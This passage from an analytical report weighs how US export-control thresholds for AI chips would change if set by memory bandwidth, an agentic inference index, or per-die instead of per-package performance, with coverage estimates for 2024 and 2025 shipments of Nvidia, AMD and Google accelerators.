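Operations and memory bandwidth give nearly the same result for 2025 because H20 sales stopped early in the year and Blackwell's lead over the H100 is similar on both measures, with about 2.4 times the bandwidth and a close to equal advantage in 8-bit arithmetic. A regulator worried about inference would therefore have had good reason to distrust the operations figures for 2024, but much less reason to distrust those for 2025.

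Setting the cutoff in bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed changes which chips a rule covers. A cutoff of 4,000 gigabytes a second would cover the H20 but exempt the H100, the chip it is based on. Google's v6e would also rank much lower. It is only 7% slower than an H100 in arithmetic, so slightly lowering an H100-level arithmetic cutoff would cover it. Slightly lowering an H100-level bandwidth cutoff would not, because the v6e has only half the H100's bandwidth.

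A bandwidth rule would also need to specify which memory counts. Most accelerators keep model weights in separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, but some makers build the memory into the processor. As *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out, Groq's inference chip has no high-bandwidth memory, yet it moves data at 150 terabytes a second. That is nearly 19 times the B200's rate. Each of these chips holds far less data, so a large model has to be spread over many of them.

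### The Inference Performance Index

A chip's performance in a large AI service depends on arithmetic, bandwidth and communication between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for all three. The index models agentic inference, in which an AI system makes many requests to a model to work through a task, often using tools. It holds the workload fixed and expresses each chip's capacity relative to Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 sold on boards with an Nvidia central processor.

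The index puts newer chips much further ahead than arithmetic throughput does. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), it rates a GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100, compared with about 2.5 times for 8-bit operations. It also gives different ratings to systems built from the same silicon. A GB300 in a rack that links 72 chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server that links eight, so each B300 in that server is equivalent to about 13 H100s.

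Memory capacity helps explain how a moderate hardware advantage can become such a large one. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with 500 billion 8-bit weights would take up 500 gigabytes, leaving 140 for users' conversations. Eight B300s have about 2,300 gigabytes, which would leave 1,800. The B300s have 3.6 times as much memory as the H100s, but almost 13 times as much room for conversations.

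SemiAnalysis explains that AI agents' long contexts put particular strain on memory capacity, and that their successive requests repeat much of the same text. Operators can save work by keeping earlier results, but only if they can store them and move them quickly to the chip that needs them.

Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent in the later total could therefore do about 77% more agentic inference than the average one a year earlier. A coverage figure based on operations leaves out most of that gain.

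The index would make the installed base look much newer. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million B300s and 4.3 million H100s and H200s. The B300s had slightly less total 8-bit computing power than the older chips, at 3.9 million H100-equivalents, but at the index's ratings they had five to nine times the inference capacity, depending on how many were in 72-chip racks. This range is somewhat too high because it treats H200s as H100s, although H200s have more memory.

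Coverage at 21,000 TPP would probably rise too. As an illustration, if the B300 were rated by the index and every other chip kept its 8-bit rating, coverage of 2025 shipments would be between 85% and 90% instead of 66%. Google's and Amazon's chips below the cutoff might also score higher on the index than their arithmetic performance suggests, since both companies link many chips together.

An inference rating also depends on the kind of work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that an AI agent's relative needs for arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity vary greatly with the task and the model. The GB300's lead over an H100 would differ for short questions with short answers, where stored conversations take up little memory.

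This would make the index hard to use as a legal cutoff. An exporter can calculate TPP from a chip's data sheet, but inference capacity depends partly on equipment the buyer may add later. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius in which a server with eight B300s produced 3.7 times as many tokens once it had access to shared storage for earlier results. Results also vary widely with load on the same system. A 72-chip Rubin system produced 804 tokens a second with five simultaneous requests and 48,929 with 1,536, although each user's text arrived a fifth as fast at the higher load.

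### Dies, packages and boards

Performance per chip also depends on what counts as one chip. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the sealed component that holds one or more dies. A Blackwell package holds two dies that work as one processor. Nvidia also mounts two of these packages on a board with a central processor and sells the board as the GB200.

| What counts as one chip | TPP, B200 | Relative to an H100 |
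|---|---|---|
| One die | 20,000 | 1.3 |
| One package | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| The two packages on a GB200 board | 80,000 | 5.1 |

US export rules measure performance per package. They calculate TPP by adding up the performance of all the processing units on an integrated circuit, and the US control list counts multichip circuits as integrated circuits. Epoch AI also rates each package separately, even when it uses the name GB200 or GB300. Nvidia's sales disclosures have counted each die as a GPU, so multiplying those counts by package ratings would give twice Blackwell's actual computing power.

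Counting dies consistently doesn't change total computing power, because twice as many units each have half the performance. It can still move those units below a cutoff. Consider a cutoff of two H100s, or about 31,700 TPP:

| Cutoff | 2025 coverage by package | 2025 coverage by die |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 TPP | 99% | about 96% |
| 15,800 TPP (one H100) | 74% | about 70% |
| 31,700 TPP (two H100s) | 66% | 0% |

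When performance is measured per package, Blackwell, Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 series meet the highest cutoff. Each divides its processing among two or more dies, and no single die is as fast as two H100s. Even at its 4-bit rate, a B300 die reaches only 30,000 TPP.

At the lower cutoffs, the losses come mostly from AMD, which builds its recent accelerators from small compute dies. An MI300X has eight, each with a TPP of about 2,600. The whole package has a TPP 4.4 times the 4,800 cutoff, but none of its dies would be covered.

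A die-based version of the January 2026 rule would also have made the B200 eligible for case-by-case review, since a single B200 die is below both of the rule's limits. Whether performance is measured per die or per chip will matter less at a threshold of two H100s once Nvidia's Rubin replaces Blackwell, because each Rubin die has more than four times the H100's 8-bit rate, according to Nvidia's specifications.

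### Findings that hold under every measure

Blackwell's lead in 2025 does not depend on the measure. It supplied about 60% of that year's 8-bit operations, 65% of its TPP and 59% of its memory bandwidth, and its share would almost certainly be higher under the index. Its share of operations is still 60% when counted by die.

The decline of chips below 4,800 TPP is nearly as robust. Their share fell from 12% in 2024 to 1% in 2025 by operations and from 26% to 5% by bandwidth. If each die counted separately, it would have fallen from about 22% to 4%. The 2024 share varies a lot between these measures, but the 2025 share is about 5% or less on all of them.

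Two other findings depend on the measure. The H20 made up a large share of 2024 shipments only when measured by memory bandwidth, and the v6e ranks just below the H100 only when measured by arithmetic performance. Coverage above 21,000 TPP can also change with the number format or the definition of a chip, even when sales figures are undisputed, so a rule with a cutoff that high would need to state both.
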